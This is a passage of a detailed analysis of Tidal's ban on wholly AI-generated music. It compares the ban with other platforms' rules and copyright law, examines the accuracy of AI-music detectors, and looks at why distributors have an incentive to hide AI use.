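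The switch from "music" to "recordings" matters to people who write their own lyrics. Suppose a woman who can't sing types her lyrics into Suno and downloads the finished song. Under the June wording, she could argue that part of the music was hers. The recording seems to be wholly AI-generated under the August wording, because lyrics belong to the composition and every sound in the recording came from Suno. However, Boles reports that a track stays on Tidal if a human artist "still writes, performs or produces", and she wrote the lyrics, so Tidal's published statements support both readings.

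On its August page, Tidal still told listeners that it allows AI-generated music, so the page does not describe the ban. Press reports on the ban quote no newer definition. Since Houghton reports that Tidal will continue to exempt compositions, the August wording is probably the best guide to what "wholly" will mean on December 9.

### Why Tidal chose a narrow line

In both June and August, Tidal cited the risk of false positives as its reason for acting only against tracks that appear to be entirely AI-generated. Under this limit, a musician who adds a generated string part to her own song is less likely to lose the song.

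Banning only fully AI-generated music also makes disputes easier to settle. If Tidal labels a track fully AI-generated, the musician can disprove it by showing that a single part is human, for example with the raw recording of her vocal. If the ban covered substantially AI-generated music, the two sides would first have to agree on how much AI is too much.

The August page undermines this advantage, though. In it, Tidal invites appeals from people whose recording it wrongly identified as wholly AI-generated and who "did not use AI to create the recording". If the detector flags a recording by a woman who sang over a Suno backing track, she meets the first condition but not the second, so she can't appeal under that wording even though Tidal's rules permit her recording. In June, Tidal had said more generally that it might review information about how a track was made.

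Banning only fully AI-generated music also spares musicians whom Tidal wants to keep. In June, Gervino praised AI for saving time and money and for helping people past a "creative roadblock". A ban on all substantial uses of AI could remove records by popular artists, and Tidal could then no longer say that almost nobody plays the music it deletes.

### The wider bans at Bandcamp and Subvert

Bandcamp bans music and audio generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI. Ars Technica describes a spectrum that runs from cleaning up audio or suggesting chords to generating an entire track from a prompt, and places Bandcamp's ban towards the far end. It doesn't specify when a generated part becomes substantial. "Substantial" could refer to how much of a recording is generated or how important the generated part is. For example, a generated lead vocal might fill only two minutes of a five-minute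 song but still be what most people remember.

Bandcamp's general manager, Dan Melnick, gave a reason for the ban that helps to explain its breadth. According to CMS, he said that music is about the process and the musician's lived experience as well as the result. He compared someone who types a prompt and calls himself a musician to someone who drives 26.2 miles and calls himself a marathon runner. On that view, a small human contribution to a mostly generated track shouldn't matter.

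Subvert, a music platform run as a cooperative, has gone further in defining a broad category of prohibited music. Its members discussed the question for ten months, and 68 of them wrote 352 forum posts. The resulting *AI Policy* prohibits works in which generative AI is "the source of creative authorship". This includes any work whose composition, vocal performance, arrangement or core sound came from AI. Under the policy, prompting a generator, choosing among its outputs or lightly editing them does not make someone the author.

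Subvert allows AI tools for mixing, mastering, pitch correction and noise reduction, and musicians don't have to disclose them. It also allows older automatic composition programs, such as those that follow rules or make weighted random choices, if the artist can explain the process and shows real creative involvement. Session Partner, a 1980s program that a commenter cited as a precedent for Suno, would probably qualify. Subvert therefore accepts that a machine may choose some of the notes, but objects to a particular technology and to how people use it.

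Subvert will consider requests for exceptions from artists who trained a model only on their own work, and from people with disabilities who need AI to make music. The second exception covers some of the people who can best argue that AI makes music more accessible. The reports on Tidal's ban mention nothing similar.

### The record industry's two labels

On July 10, 2026, several music organisations proposed a shared set of AI labels. They included IFPI, which represents record companies worldwide, its American counterpart the RIAA, the organisers of the Grammys and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA. IFPI's *Music community introduces new labelling program to distinguish generative AI* (2026) describes the scheme as voluntary and gives two definitions:

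- A recording is "AI-Generated" if generative AI produced all or "the primary portion" of its creative elements.
- A recording is "AI-Assisted" if people substantially created it and performed the lead vocal and primary instruments, but used generative AI for some expressive elements.

WIN's *Music Community Introduces New Labelling Program to Distinguish Generative AI* adds that, for example, a generated lead vocal or "key instrumental performance" is enough to make a recording AI-Generated, even if people did the rest. The organisations wrote that their labels would distinguish "wholly AI recordings" from those with limited AI use, but their definition of AI-Generated covers many recordings that are only partly generated.

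The definitions don't cover lyrics, compositions, videos or cover art. So the organisations, like Tidal, for now don't object if a band plays a song written by a chatbot without disclosing it. Apple's rule is broader because its tags apply wherever AI made a "material portion" of the composition, and Pulse Nigeria's *Apple Music Will Start Adding Labels to AI-Generated Songs* notes that this includes the lyrics.

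The industry can use a wide definition because it proposes only to inform listeners. The RIAA's head, Mitch Glazier, said artists who want to use AI should be able to, and called transparency "the best way to have it both ways", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Record industry proposes AI labeling system for streaming platforms*. The trade body for Spotify, Apple and other streaming companies did not say whether its members would use the labels. ARIA, the Australian record industry's trade body, has published the same definitions on its website.

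*We Need a Taxonomy* (2026), an article from the American law firm Venable, argues that labeling songs either "AI" or "Not AI" is "too crude for music because music is layered". It argues for disclosures that explain what AI did, as Spotify's credits try to do. Such disclosures would tell interested listeners more, but they wouldn't help Tidal, which has to decide whether to keep or remove the whole recording.

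### Human authorship in copyright law

Copyright law does not require a decision about whether a whole work is AI-generated, because it can protect only the human parts. The US Copyright Office took this view in January 2025, in the second part of its report on copyright and AI. According to Venable's summary, copyright can cover human expression in a work that includes AI material, but not purely AI-generated material.

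The US Copyright Office concluded that, with current generators, prompts alone don't give users enough control over the output to count as its authors. A user can still own lyrics she wrote that remain recognisable in the song. She may also own a creative arrangement of generated fragments, or her changes to them, but not the fragments themselves.

In March 2025, a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had named his AI system as the sole author of a picture, so the judges didn't have to decide how much human work is enough. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

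Bloomberg Government's *AI-Generated Music Poses Legal Quandaries Around Transparency* describes the harder question, which remains open, as deciding when human input counts as authorship and when it is only technical support. CMS finds similar uncertainty in other countries.

Someone who adds a triangle part to a Suno song may own that performance, but it gives them no claim to the generated vocals or guitars. Under Tidal's definition, the triangle part could still be enough to keep the whole recording on the service.

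### Six hard cases

The table applies the wording of five rules to the same six recordings. The entries are interpretations, and the organisations may decide some cases differently.

| Recording | Tidal's ban | Bandcamp's ban | Apple's tags | Industry's AI label | What US copyright may protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's lyrics, with the tune, vocals and instruments generated | Unclear | Not allowed | Track and composition | AI-Generated | The lyrics |
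| A person singing her own song over a generated backing | Allowed | Probably not allowed | Track | AI-Generated | The song and her vocal |
| A generated song that a band records anew | Allowed | Unclear | Composition | None | The band's performance |
| A generated track that a person edits and mixes by hand | Unclear | Not allowed | Track and composition | AI-Generated | Her edits, if they are creative enough |
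| A song people wrote and played, with a generated lead vocal | Allowed, unless it impersonates a singer | Probably not allowed | Track | AI-Generated | Everything except the generated vocal |
| An unedited song from a licensed model | Removed | Not allowed | Track and composition | AI-Generated | Nothing, if the user only wrote prompts |

Under the industry's definition, five of these six recordings are AI-Generated, but Tidal's rule clearly removes only the unedited song. When Tidal starts to reject tracks by their metadata, it could therefore reject music that it has promised to accept. For example, a distributor might mark a singer's track "AI-Generated" because its backing is generated. Tidal would need a separate field for wholly AI-generated recordings to tell them apart from tracks like this.

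Two entries under Tidal are unclear because its statements describe the limit differently. Every component of the edited track is AI-generated sound. But Boles reports that a human artist who "produces" a track can keep it on the service, and editing and mixing are a large part of a producer's work.

Subvert would refuse all six recordings by default, including the band's version of a generated song, because it requires both the composition and the performance to be human. It would accept a generated lead vocal if the model was trained only on the artist's own voice, or if the artist had documented consent from the person whose voice it copied. The artist behind the edited track could petition for an exception by arguing that she had substantially transformed the material.

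The five rules in the table treat the unedited song from a licensed model like any other unedited generated song, because they cover how people made the recording or what they disclose about it, not whether anyone paid the musicians whose work trained the generator. Subvert, however, considers training data in its rule on generated vocals and when an artist asks for an exception.

### Adding a triangle

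As soon as Tidal announced its June policy, listeners saw a loophole in its narrow definition of fully AI-generated music. iMusician's *TIDAL Introduces AI Policy, Bans Fully AI-Generated Tracks From Generating Royalties* quotes a Reddit user who asked what would happen "if you make an AI song and layer it with you playing the triangle". The user wrote that such a track could earn royalties and avoid the AI label, which is correct under Tidal's definition because one component would be human.

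The ban makes this loophole more valuable. In the summer, a person who added a triangle part could avoid an AI label and collect whatever small royalties the song earned. From December 9, the triangle part could determine whether the song appears on Tidal at all. Exploiting the loophole also takes very little work. A spammer could record one triangle part and use a program to mix it into thousands of generated songs without slowing the uploads.

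Tidal's detector may still flag a song whose only human part is a triangle, since nearly everything else in it is generated. The uploader could not honestly use the August appeal, which is only for people who used no AI. Tidal would then be enforcing a wider rule than the one it wrote. That would stop people from avoiding the ban by adding a triangle, but it would also put singers who use generated backing at risk of being flagged, even though they contribute far more to their songs.

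Tidal could close the loophole by refusing to count trivial human parts, but it would then have to decide which parts are trivial, a question of degree that it avoided by choosing the word "wholly". A triangle part in a three-minute pop song surely is trivial, but a whispered phrase that a dance producer repeats throughout a track may be the track's most important feature.

### What a wide line requires

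Bandcamp and Subvert already face those questions. Bandcamp reserves the right to remove music on suspicion that it is AI-generated, so it doesn't have to prove how much of a recording is generated, but artists have little idea whether their music is allowed. Subvert plans to pay a panel of members to review disputed works. The reviewers will give the most weight to whether an artist can describe in detail how they made the music, and will treat vague answers as a warning sign. Subvert will publish anonymous summaries of its decisions so that later artists can see how it applied the rules.

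That is a fairer way to judge an album than a percentage would be, but it takes time. If only 1% of the roughly 190,000 tracks that reach Tidal each day needed a ten-minute review, the company would need about 40 people reviewing tracks eight hours a day, every day. They would also have to reach similar decisions about similar songs, in every genre and language on the service.

Tidal is waiting for better detection before it acts on substantially AI-generated recordings. Even if a detector could identify every generated sound in a recording, Tidal would still have to decide how many to allow and whether a generated voice matters more than generated drums.

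As a compromise based on the industry's definitions, Tidal could remove a recording if both the lead vocal and the main instruments were generated, rather than estimate a percentage. It would then remove a Suno song with an added triangle part but keep a song in which a woman sings over a generated backing. This rule would work well for most pop and country songs, but less well for a techno track with no singer and no obvious main instrument.

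If Tidal later extends its policy to substantially AI-generated recordings, musicians could also lose tracks they released in good faith under the current rules, such as a song with a generated backing. Venable recommends that music software help people keep evidence of what they contributed, mainly so that they can prove authorship. The same evidence might also help them keep their music on Tidal.

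### Whether the definition matches people's objections

Tidal's definition fits Andersen's complaint about volume fairly well, because most songs that need a human performance take longer to make. This will hold until spammers begin to reuse one recorded performance, such as a triangle part, in many songs.

Tidal's definition of fully AI-generated music is a poor measure of effort. Melnick objects to people who skip the work of making music, but Tidal might remove a record that someone spent a month assembling from generated fragments, and would allow one with a single careless vocal take over a backing track generated with Suno. Bandcamp's wording also rules out the assembled record. Subvert comes closer to measuring effort because its panel considers whether an artist invested "significant creative labor", but it applies this test only to artists who used AI, and not, for example, to a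 musician who records ten minutes of guitar feedback.

Tidal's definition is even less effective against deception, because it doesn't depend on what the artist tells listeners. If the creators of The Velvet Sundown hired a guitarist to play on each song, the band would still be imaginary, but its recordings would no longer be wholly AI-generated.

The ban may make some partly generated music more misleading. Tidal has put AI labels only on wholly AI-generated recordings, so once it deletes those, it will have nothing left to label under its current rules. A song with AI-generated vocals and drums and one human guitar part will look the same as a song by a real band. Because Tidal has advertised a ban on AI music, some subscribers will assume that people made everything they hear there. Tidal could prevent this by asking distributors to declare partial use of AI and showing those declarations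 to listeners, as Apple plans to do.

Of the objections to AI music, the one about musicians losing work fits Tidal's definition least well. If a singer generates the parts she used to pay a drummer, a bassist and two guitarists to play, four musicians lose work, but Tidal accepts the recording because she still sings on it. Tidal deletes a fully generated song by someone who would never have hired a musician, even though that song probably took no work from performers.

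In June, Tidal said that its priority was paying for works "produced, written, and performed by people", according to Music Business Worldwide. But the ban requires people to do only one of those three things. Songwriters get the least protection, because Tidal has explicitly decided not to act on AI-generated compositions. A record company could stop commissioning songs, have its singers perform songs written by a chatbot, and still deliver all the recordings to Tidal.

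## Whether detectors are reliable enough to justify deletion

Tidal's narrow definition protects human musicians only if its detector can tell their recordings from generated ones. A detector can miss an AI-generated track, which then stays on the service, or it can flag a track that people made (a false positive), which Tidal will then delete or refuse.

### The traces a decoder leaves

Most music generators work in two stages. The first produces a compressed description of a piece of music, and the second, the decoder, expands that description into sound. In *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025) proposed detecting the decoder and ignoring the music, so their detector, built at Deezer, doesn't have to judge whether a melody or a lyric sounds human.

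A decoder works in steps, each of which turns one value into several. It repeats the same calculation at regular intervals, which adds small peaks of energy at evenly spaced frequencies. The music often masks these peaks, but software can isolate them.

A second Deezer paper from 2025, *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts*, worked out mathematically where the peaks fall. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026) summarise the result in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*. A step that receives f values per second and turns each into k values leaves peaks at 0, f, 2f and so on. The number of peaks is k ÷ 2, rounded down, plus 1. For example, a step that expands 11,025 values per second fourfold, to the CD rate of 44,100, leaves three peaks, at 0, 11,025 and 22,050 hertz. Real decoders chain several steps, whose peaks combine into a denser pattern.

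The pattern of peaks depends on the decoder's design, not on the music it learned from. Deezer's researchers trained the same decoder on three different music collections, and the peaks stayed in the same places. A company that retrains its generator on licensed music should therefore leave the same peaks if it keeps the decoder's design, but may leave new ones if it changes the design.

Deezer's method finds the pattern by averaging a track's frequencies over time and subtracting the smooth part of the curve, which leaves only sharp peaks. A simple statistical model then uses the peaks between 5,000 and 16,000 hertz to estimate whether a generator made the track. The method was more than 99% accurate in the researchers' experiments. Someone who disputes a result can also look at the peaks it was based on, while the basis for a large neural network's result is much harder to examine.

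### Learning from examples

The other common method is to train a neural network on many examples of human and generated music and let it find the differences, but it may learn the wrong ones. If the human examples are mostly classical and the generated ones mostly pop, the network may only learn to recognise classical music.

Afchar and colleagues avoided this by making their own pairs. They compressed 25,000 human recordings and rebuilt each one in nine ways with several decoders, which gave them 250,000 tracks including the originals. Each original and its rebuilt versions contained the same song at the same audio bitrate, so they differed only in the traces the decoder left. The best network classified 99.8% of snippets correctly, though each lasted less than a second. It also detected 99.9% of 2,500 snippets from songs that a complete generator had made from text prompts.

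The network wrongly flagged 0.3% of the snippets of human-made music, which is 15 times the error rate that Tidal's supplier claims. A service can combine many snippets from each track, so its error rate for whole tracks could be lower.

The network learned to flag human performances that had passed through a decoder. A detector trained this way might also flag a singer's own vocal if she cleaned it up with an AI tool that rebuilds the sound in a similar way.

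Afchar and colleagues also warn against reading a detector's score as a "percentage of AI content". A score of 90% does not mean 90% of a recording is generated. Tidal's ban depends on whether every component is generated, which a single score for the whole track can't show.

### Altered audio and new generators

Detectors' near-perfect scores come from tests on tracks that resemble their training data. When Afchar and colleagues altered generated audio in ways ordinary users might, accuracy fell sharply for several kinds of alteration, in some cases almost to zero. It also fell almost to zero when they trained a network on one family of decoders and tested it on another.

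In the tests on altered audio, the network still classified more than 99% of human recordings correctly, but it misclassified many AI tracks as human. This was apparently because it labelled a track human whenever it detected no familiar traces. If other detectors behave like this, they will miss AI music from a new generator, but the risk of wrongly deleting human musicians' work will not rise much.

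Later studies found similar weaknesses. In *The AI Music Arms Race* (2025), Cros Vila, Sturm and colleagues assembled 30,000 full tracks, a third of them made by humans, and found that a simple technical change to the files easily fooled a commercial detector. Dugelay and colleagues identify that detector as the one from Ircam Amplify, which now supplies Tidal.

*Assessing AI-generated music detection in real-world broadcast monitoring* (López-Ayala, Garcia de la Cruz and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on clean recordings and on 40 hours of real television, where people talk over the music. Its score fell from 0.99 on the clean recordings to 0.19 on television, with 1 being perfect. A version trained on mixtures of speech and music scored 0.47. Tidal receives clean files, so its detector has an easier task.

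Developers can fix a detector's weakness once they know about it. Dugelay and colleagues built a small detector that stays near-perfect under one common alteration that had defeated earlier detectors, and they trained and tested it on music from Suno v5, among other generators. But Afchar and colleagues expect that there will always be another alteration or generator nobody has prepared for, and they compare the work to updating antivirus software. Bob Sturm, who co-wrote the study with 30,000 tracks, makes the same point in a MyJoyOnline feature, describing an "AI music arms race". Tidal's ban will therefore catch careless uploaders more reliably than those determined to evade detection.

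### What Tidal's supplier claims

Ircam Amplify is the commercial arm of IRCAM, a French institute that has researched music and sound since the 1970s. IRCAM describes the company's detector as one of the most accurate third-party detectors in the world. The company claimed 98.5% accuracy at launch, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Ircam Amplify unveils AI tool to detect AI-generated music*. It now claims 99% accuracy and less than 0.02% false positives, according to Houghton.

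Accuracy counts both AI tracks the detector misses and human tracks it wrongly flags, while the false positive rate counts only the wrongly flagged human tracks. If the company tested equal numbers of human and AI tracks, its two figures imply that the detector missed about 2% of the AI tracks. It would then have missed about a hundred AI tracks for every human track it wrongly flagged, which is the right way to err when deciding what to delete.

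Both numbers come from the vendor, and Boles points out that the 0.02% is unaudited. In early 2025, Afchar and colleagues criticised commercial music detectors, including Ircam Amplify's, because the companies kept their code closed and published no research that others could check.

A rate as low as 0.02% is also hard to verify, since it means one mistake in 5,000 human tracks. López-Ayala and colleagues set five detectors so strictly that none flagged any of 5,000 human recordings. A detector with that result could still have a true false-positive rate of 0.06%, three times Ircam Amplify's figure. To support the company's claim with 95% confidence, an auditor would need to test about 15,000 human tracks and find no false positives.

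### An independent test

*MUSEBENCH* (Liu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 detectors and ran Ircam Amplify's on 1,990 human tracks and 4,500 AI-generated ones. That detector wrongly flagged 9% of the human tracks, or about 179. At its claimed false-positive rate, it should have flagged one at most.

The detector caught all 250 Suno tracks in the sample but missed 30% of Udio's and 79% of those from Google's Lyria. Across all ten generators, it missed 29%. The researchers also altered the tracks in eight ways, seven of which raised the overall miss rate above 40%.

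Some features of the test may make the detector look worse than it is at Tidal. The researchers gave it only ten seconds of each track, and they found that longer extracts generally improve detection. They also counted a track as AI-generated whenever the detector's confidence reached 50%, whereas Tidal can require much higher confidence before it deletes anything. But the Suno tracks came from versions 2 to 3.5, so the perfect score on them doesn't show how well the detector recognises the current v6.

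If Tidal scanned its whole catalogue, its detector cannot be wrongly flagging 9% of human recordings, because Tidal has tagged only 6.3% of the catalogue, and that includes the real AI-generated tracks. Most of Tidal's 27 million tags are probably right, since Deezer's daily counts also add up to tens of millions of generated tracks since the start of 2025. But if one tag in ten were wrong, the false positive rate would be about 0.7%, more than 30 times the rate Ircam Amplify claims.

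The detector's uneven performance may also inflate Suno's apparent share of AI-generated tracks. Tidal attributes 94% of its tagged tracks to Suno. If the detector catches nearly every Suno track but only half of those from other generators, Suno's true share is closer to 89%.

The detectors that Liu and colleagues trained themselves produced a more worrying result for human musicians. Several had made almost no mistakes on human music from familiar collections. But when tested on 8,672 tracks that people had uploaded to the Free Music Archive before 2010, long before Suno existed, the best neural network wrongly flagged 20%, and most of the others flagged more than 40%. Deezer's peak-finding method did best, wrongly flagging 5.6%.

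These results weaken the reassurance from Deezer's earlier tests, in which detectors almost always recognised human music. They show why a low error rate on the vendor's own test tracks may not hold for an unusual genre or an old home recording, although they do not cover Ircam Amplify's detector.

Spotify, which uses outside detectors only as one signal among several, is more sceptical of them than Tidal. According to the vendor blog Dynamoi, Spotify's global head of marketing and policy has said that detection tools produce many false positives and do not help enforce its policies. Deezer's head of research, Manuel Moussallam, told MyJoyOnline that his company's detector has kept a low false positive rate. Both companies have a commercial interest in whether detectors are seen as reliable, since Deezer sells its detector and Spotify plans to sell an AI remix tool.

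### How many human tracks a ban could hit

Even a small error rate matters at Tidal's scale. Only tracks that aren't AI-generated can be wrongly flagged, and Tidal receives about 106,000 to 113,000 of these a day. Boles instead applies the 0.02% rate to the 80,000 AI-generated tracks.

The table compares Ircam Amplify's claimed rate with an illustrative rate of 1%. The last two columns cover tracks already on Tidal. They use both possible catalogue sizes because it is unclear whether Tidal's percentage refers to about 430 million tracks or about 100 million.

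| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged per day | Per year | In a catalogue of 430 million | In a catalogue of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (claimed) | 21 to 23 | About 8,000 | About 80,000 | About 15,000 |
| 1% (illustration) | 1,060 to 1,130 | About 400,000 | About 4 million | About 730,000 |

At the claimed rate, about one rejection in 3,800 would be a mistake. At 1%, it would be one in 75.

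These proportions depend on the mix of music as well as the detector. Liu and colleagues report that 98.6% of the tracks that Ircam Amplify's detector flagged were AI-generated, but that figure applies to a collection with nine AI tracks for every human one. With equal numbers of AI and human tracks, the same error rates would reduce it to about 89%.

Mistakes are also likely to cluster by album. If an unusual synthesizer or an AI mastering tool causes the detector to flag one song, it may cause it to flag the rest of the album too. The 8,000 tracks a year might then be 800 albums of ten songs, so fewer musicians would be harmed, but each would lose a whole release.

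Tidal could clear most of its older music without a detector. López-Ayala and colleagues took their human examples from releases of 2020 to 2022, before generators could produce music of comparable quality. Tidal could likewise exempt every track it received before Suno launched in December 2023. It would need to use its own delivery records, because the uploader supplies the release date in the metadata.

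At today's pace, about 120 million tracks that the detector didn't flag would have arrived since Suno's launch, though the true number is probably lower. Exempting tracks older than Suno would reduce the expected mistakes in the larger catalogue from about 80,000 to 24,000 at the claimed error rate.

Tidal could easily use the same records to check Ircam Amplify's claim. It could run the detector on a million tracks that it received before 2023 and publish the number of flags. If the claimed false-positive rate of 0.02% is right, the detector should flag about 200. The test might slightly understate the rate for current music, because more musicians now use AI tools that could leave traces, but it would use Tidal's own catalogue and a far larger sample than Liu and colleagues had.

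### Why deletion requires more certainty than a label

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on what happens to flagged tracks. At the claimed rate, Tidal would remove about 3,800 AI-generated tracks for each human one. At a 1% error rate, it would remove about 75. Deletion at 1% makes sense only if removing those 75 tracks does more good than losing one musician's recording does harm.

That benefit looks small given a figure Tidal uses to argue for the ban. Tidal reports that 96% of tagged tracks had no plays in three months, so perhaps three of the 75 had a listener. If nobody plays the other 72, leaving them up does little harm, and there is less reason to risk a mistake by deleting them. The wrongly deleted track may also have few listeners, but its creator loses the chance to find more.

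A wrong label also does harm, and it can be worse than a wrong deletion in one respect, because it publicly suggests that a musician's work is fake, whereas most people may not notice a deletion. But fans can listen to a labelled track and dispute the label. Outsiders can't easily find out which recordings Tidal has deleted, let alone check its decisions. Boles reports that Tidal will keep publishing its findings, which could include the number of successful appeals.

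Doubts about detectors don't justify doing nothing. David Hoffman, a Duke University professor who studies AI-generated music, told MyJoyOnline that there is a "lobbying message" in the claim that nobody can draw the line and so nobody should act. He proposes that services at least label fully AI-generated tracks, then assess the rest of the problem. Services can use a less certain detector for labeling than for deletion, because a wrong label is easier to undo.

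Tidal is small, so a musician whose song is deleted there can usually still release it elsewhere. That protection would weaken if distributors adopted the same detector, as Ircam Amplify's chief executive, Nathalie Birocheau, recommends in Houghton's article. A false positive could then keep a song off every service the distributor supplies. Tidal would be unlikely to catch the mistake, because it would be using the same detector.

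A different detector would provide a better second check. López-Ayala and colleagues classified a track as AI-generated only if all five of their detectors agreed. Tidal could require two detectors to agree before it deleted a track, and label the track instead if they disagreed. This would help less if both detectors relied on the same traces, since an AI tool that caused an error in one might cause the same error in the other.

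Birocheau says a detection company should "be clear about where the evidence is inconclusive", so Ircam Amplify evidently expects some inconclusive results. Tidal did not explain in its announcement how it will treat them.

### Appealing a mistake

In August 2026, an artist could challenge an AI tag through Tidal's support form by requesting an "AI flag review" and selecting the option for a wrongly tagged track. People could also use the form to report AI-generated tracks that Tidal had missed. Tidal's policy page gave no deadline for a decision and no guidance on what evidence an artist should send.

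Tidal offered the appeal only to people who had used no AI, which excluded some of the musicians most likely to need it. A generated drum part in an otherwise human recording may contain the traces that the detector looks for. Tidal could include these musicians by inviting appeals from anyone whose recording is not wholly AI-generated, which is the test in the ban itself.

Artists also have to learn about a mistake before they can appeal. They could see a tag beside their track, but when Tidal refuses a new delivery, it deals with the distributor, so the artist depends on the distributor to pass on the news, ideally before the release date. The distributor iMusician warns in *What Is an AI False Positive* that detectors sometimes flag songs made entirely by people.

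Proving that a person made a song can be difficult. Nialler9 describes a dispute over a song by the artist Fenix, who answered accusations of AI use with a video showing the song's separate parts in a recording program. Critics replied that someone could extract similar parts from a finished AI-generated track, and the video later disappeared. A co-founder of Treblo, an AI music platform, then said that the song came from Treblo.

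An honest musician might offer the same kind of evidence and face the same doubts. Early demos and raw vocal takes would be more convincing, but not everyone keeps them. Reviewers can also make mistakes. Fulton, who manually checks tracks for an independent database of suspected AI music on Spotify, told 404 Media that false positives were "going to happen".

A detector that people can inspect would make appeals fairer, which Dugelay and colleagues give as a reason to keep detectors interpretable. If a reviewer could see which peaks caused a flag, and those peaks matched a tool the singer admitted using on her vocal, her account would be more believable. Liu and colleagues received only scores and labels from the commercial detectors they tested, though Tidal may get more detail from Ircam Amplify.

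Tidal would also have to find the honest appeals among the dishonest ones. At the claimed error rate, it would wrongly flag about 22 tracks a day. If the uploaders of 1% of the correctly rejected tracks also appealed, they would send more than 800 appeals a day, and fewer than 3% of all appeals would be justified. After rejecting dozens of appeals in a row, reviewers might dismiss the next one too quickly.

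Tidal could review appeals first from artists whose music it carried before 2023, since they clearly made music without Suno. Newcomers would have no such record, so they would wait longer.

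## Whether suppliers will declare AI use honestly

The company that delivers a track can also tell Tidal that it is AI-generated. But from December 9, Tidal will reject any track declared as wholly AI-generated, so suppliers have a good reason not to declare such tracks honestly.

### The AI fields in a delivery

Record companies and distributors deliver music to streaming services in a common message format, the Electronic Release Notification. DDEX, the industry body that maintains it, said in April 2025 that suppliers could now indicate whether AI had generated all, part or none of the music. DDEX describes this as "for now, a very simple level" of information.

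LabelGrid's *XML reference*, a technical guide for companies that send releases through its system, explains the three AI fields:

- **ContainsAI** applies to a recording, a cover image or a whole release. Its value is None, Partly or All.
- **AiContribution** uses the same three values for a single credit, such as producer.
- **SpecialContributor** replaces a person's name with "GenerativeAI" when AI performed a role entirely.

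If a musician writes, plays and produces a song but uses an AI-generated voice, the recording is marked "Partly", her producer credit is marked "None", and the vocalist is listed as "GenerativeAI". The same fields can show that AI supplied the lyrics, an instrument or the production. In LabelGrid's system, they don't name the generator, so Tidal couldn't use them to tell whether the model was licensed.

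LabelGrid applies the value All to more than the fully AI-generated recordings that Tidal bans. It asks about the recording and the composition separately, then marks the track with the higher answer. If a band plays a song written entirely by a chatbot, LabelGrid marks the track All, even though Tidal has said it will not act on AI-generated compositions. An album that people wrote and performed also gets a release-level All if its cover is fully AI-generated.

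Tidal would wrongly reject both if it relied on those values alone. It could avoid this by also checking the credits, which would list the human players. Sound Credit (2026), which makes music-credit software, says that under the standard, a recording marked All can have only AI contributors. By that rule, the band's track should be marked Partly.

The value "partly" is too broad to help Tidal extend its ban to substantially AI-generated recordings. LabelGrid uses it for both minor assistance and "material portions", so a singer who used AI for a small repair would declare the same value as someone who added a triangle part to a song generated with Suno.

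Many distributors have worked on the standard. Spotify named 19 partners in September 2025, including DistroKid, CD Baby, Believe, Amuse and RouteNote, but they don't necessarily all send the information. Spotify accepts AI credits only from selected suppliers during its test, and older versions of the message format have no AI fields. Interspace Music's *Spotify AI Credits Went Live. Disclosure Only Travels Through Your Distributor* states that the field is blank for most music because distributors never set up the connection. An uploader's honest answer on a form may therefore never reach Tidal.

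### What distributors accept

DistroKid's policy matters most. *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit* (Houghton, 2026) reports that DistroKid delivers an estimated 30% to 40% of all new music. Its share of AI-generated music is probably much larger. In a study by the trade body IFPI, 75.8% of the AI-generated tracks had come through DistroKid.

DistroKid asks uploaders to add AI credits for generated audio, lyrics or compositions, but not for pitch correction or AI-assisted mixing. Music In Africa's *DistroKid introduces AI disclosure process for new music uploads* says the questions cover only new uploads and that DistroKid relies on the uploader's answers, not on a detector. DistroKid accepts wholly AI-generated songs if the uploader owns the rights and avoids voice cloning and mass spam, according to Dynamoi's *DistroKid AI Music* (2026). A subscription with unlimited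 uploads costs $22.99 a year.

TuneCore, which belongs to Believe, distributes AI-generated music only if the model was trained on fully licensed data, even if AI made just one part of the track. It names Google's Flow Music as an approved tool. TuneCore could therefore accept a song generated entirely with Flow Music, which Tidal bans, and refuse a singer's recording with one guitar part from a model trained on unlicensed data, which Tidal allows. TuneCore's policy doesn't rule out wholly AI-generated music, although some guides, including the newsletter stvdio, report that it does.

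Believe and TuneCore don't rely on suppliers' honesty alone. AI Musicpreneur (2026) reported that in April 2026 both companies were automatically blocking music from unlicensed generators, using a detector they said identified the source model with 99% reliability.

CD Baby rejects fully AI-generated works, according to *Distributors That Accept AI Music* (2026), a guide by the marketing company Dynamoi. Some smaller distributors are stricter than Tidal. Unchained Music's *Statement on AI Music* rules out tracks made "substantially or entirely" by AI and bars the use of Suno and Udio. eMastered refuses any track with generated music or vocals because of its agreements with distribution partners, though it allows AI-written lyrics. Identity Music's *AI Music* states that the company offers limited distribution for partly generated tracks, which uploaders must declare.

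No distributor appears to have responded publicly to Tidal's ban by December 6, but some existing policies suggest what they could do. Tunearo, a small distributor that accepts AI-generated music, has promised to apply whatever rules streaming services introduce. LANDR requires uploaders to disclose AI-generated elements and, according to Dynamoi, keeps such music off Deezer, Pandora and other services. A distributor could comply with Tidal's ban in the same way, by not sending declared tracks to Tidal.

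### When hiding AI use pays

A small model shows why Tidal can't count on honest declarations. Suppose a wholly AI-generated track is worth V to its uploader if Tidal carries it. If the uploader declares the AI use, Tidal rejects the track and the uploader gains nothing. If the uploader hides it, Tidal catches the track with probability p and imposes a penalty F; otherwise the uploader gains V.

expected gain from hiding = (1 − p) × V − p × F

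Honesty pays only when p × F is greater than (1 − p) × V.

Suppose an AI-generated track is worth $1 to its supplier and Tidal catches 90% of undeclared ones. With no penalty, an undeclared track earns its supplier 10 cents on average, or $100 for a thousand tracks. Suppliers do better by declaring once the penalty exceeds about 11 cents per track caught.

If the only consequence of being caught hiding AI use is rejection, a supplier loses nothing by hiding it, because Tidal would also have rejected the track if the supplier had declared it. Suppliers therefore gain by hiding it unless the detector catches every such track. A better detector reduces the penalty Tidal needs, but Tidal still needs one.

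The next table gives the penalty at which a supplier does equally well by declaring AI use or hiding it, for a track worth $1. The first rate follows from Ircam Amplify's accuracy claims, and the last two come from the test by Liu and colleagues.

| Share of hidden tracks caught | Basis | Break-even penalty per caught track |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | Ircam Amplify's claims | 2 cents |
| 90% | The example above | 11 cents |
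| 71% | Independent test, all generators | 41 cents |
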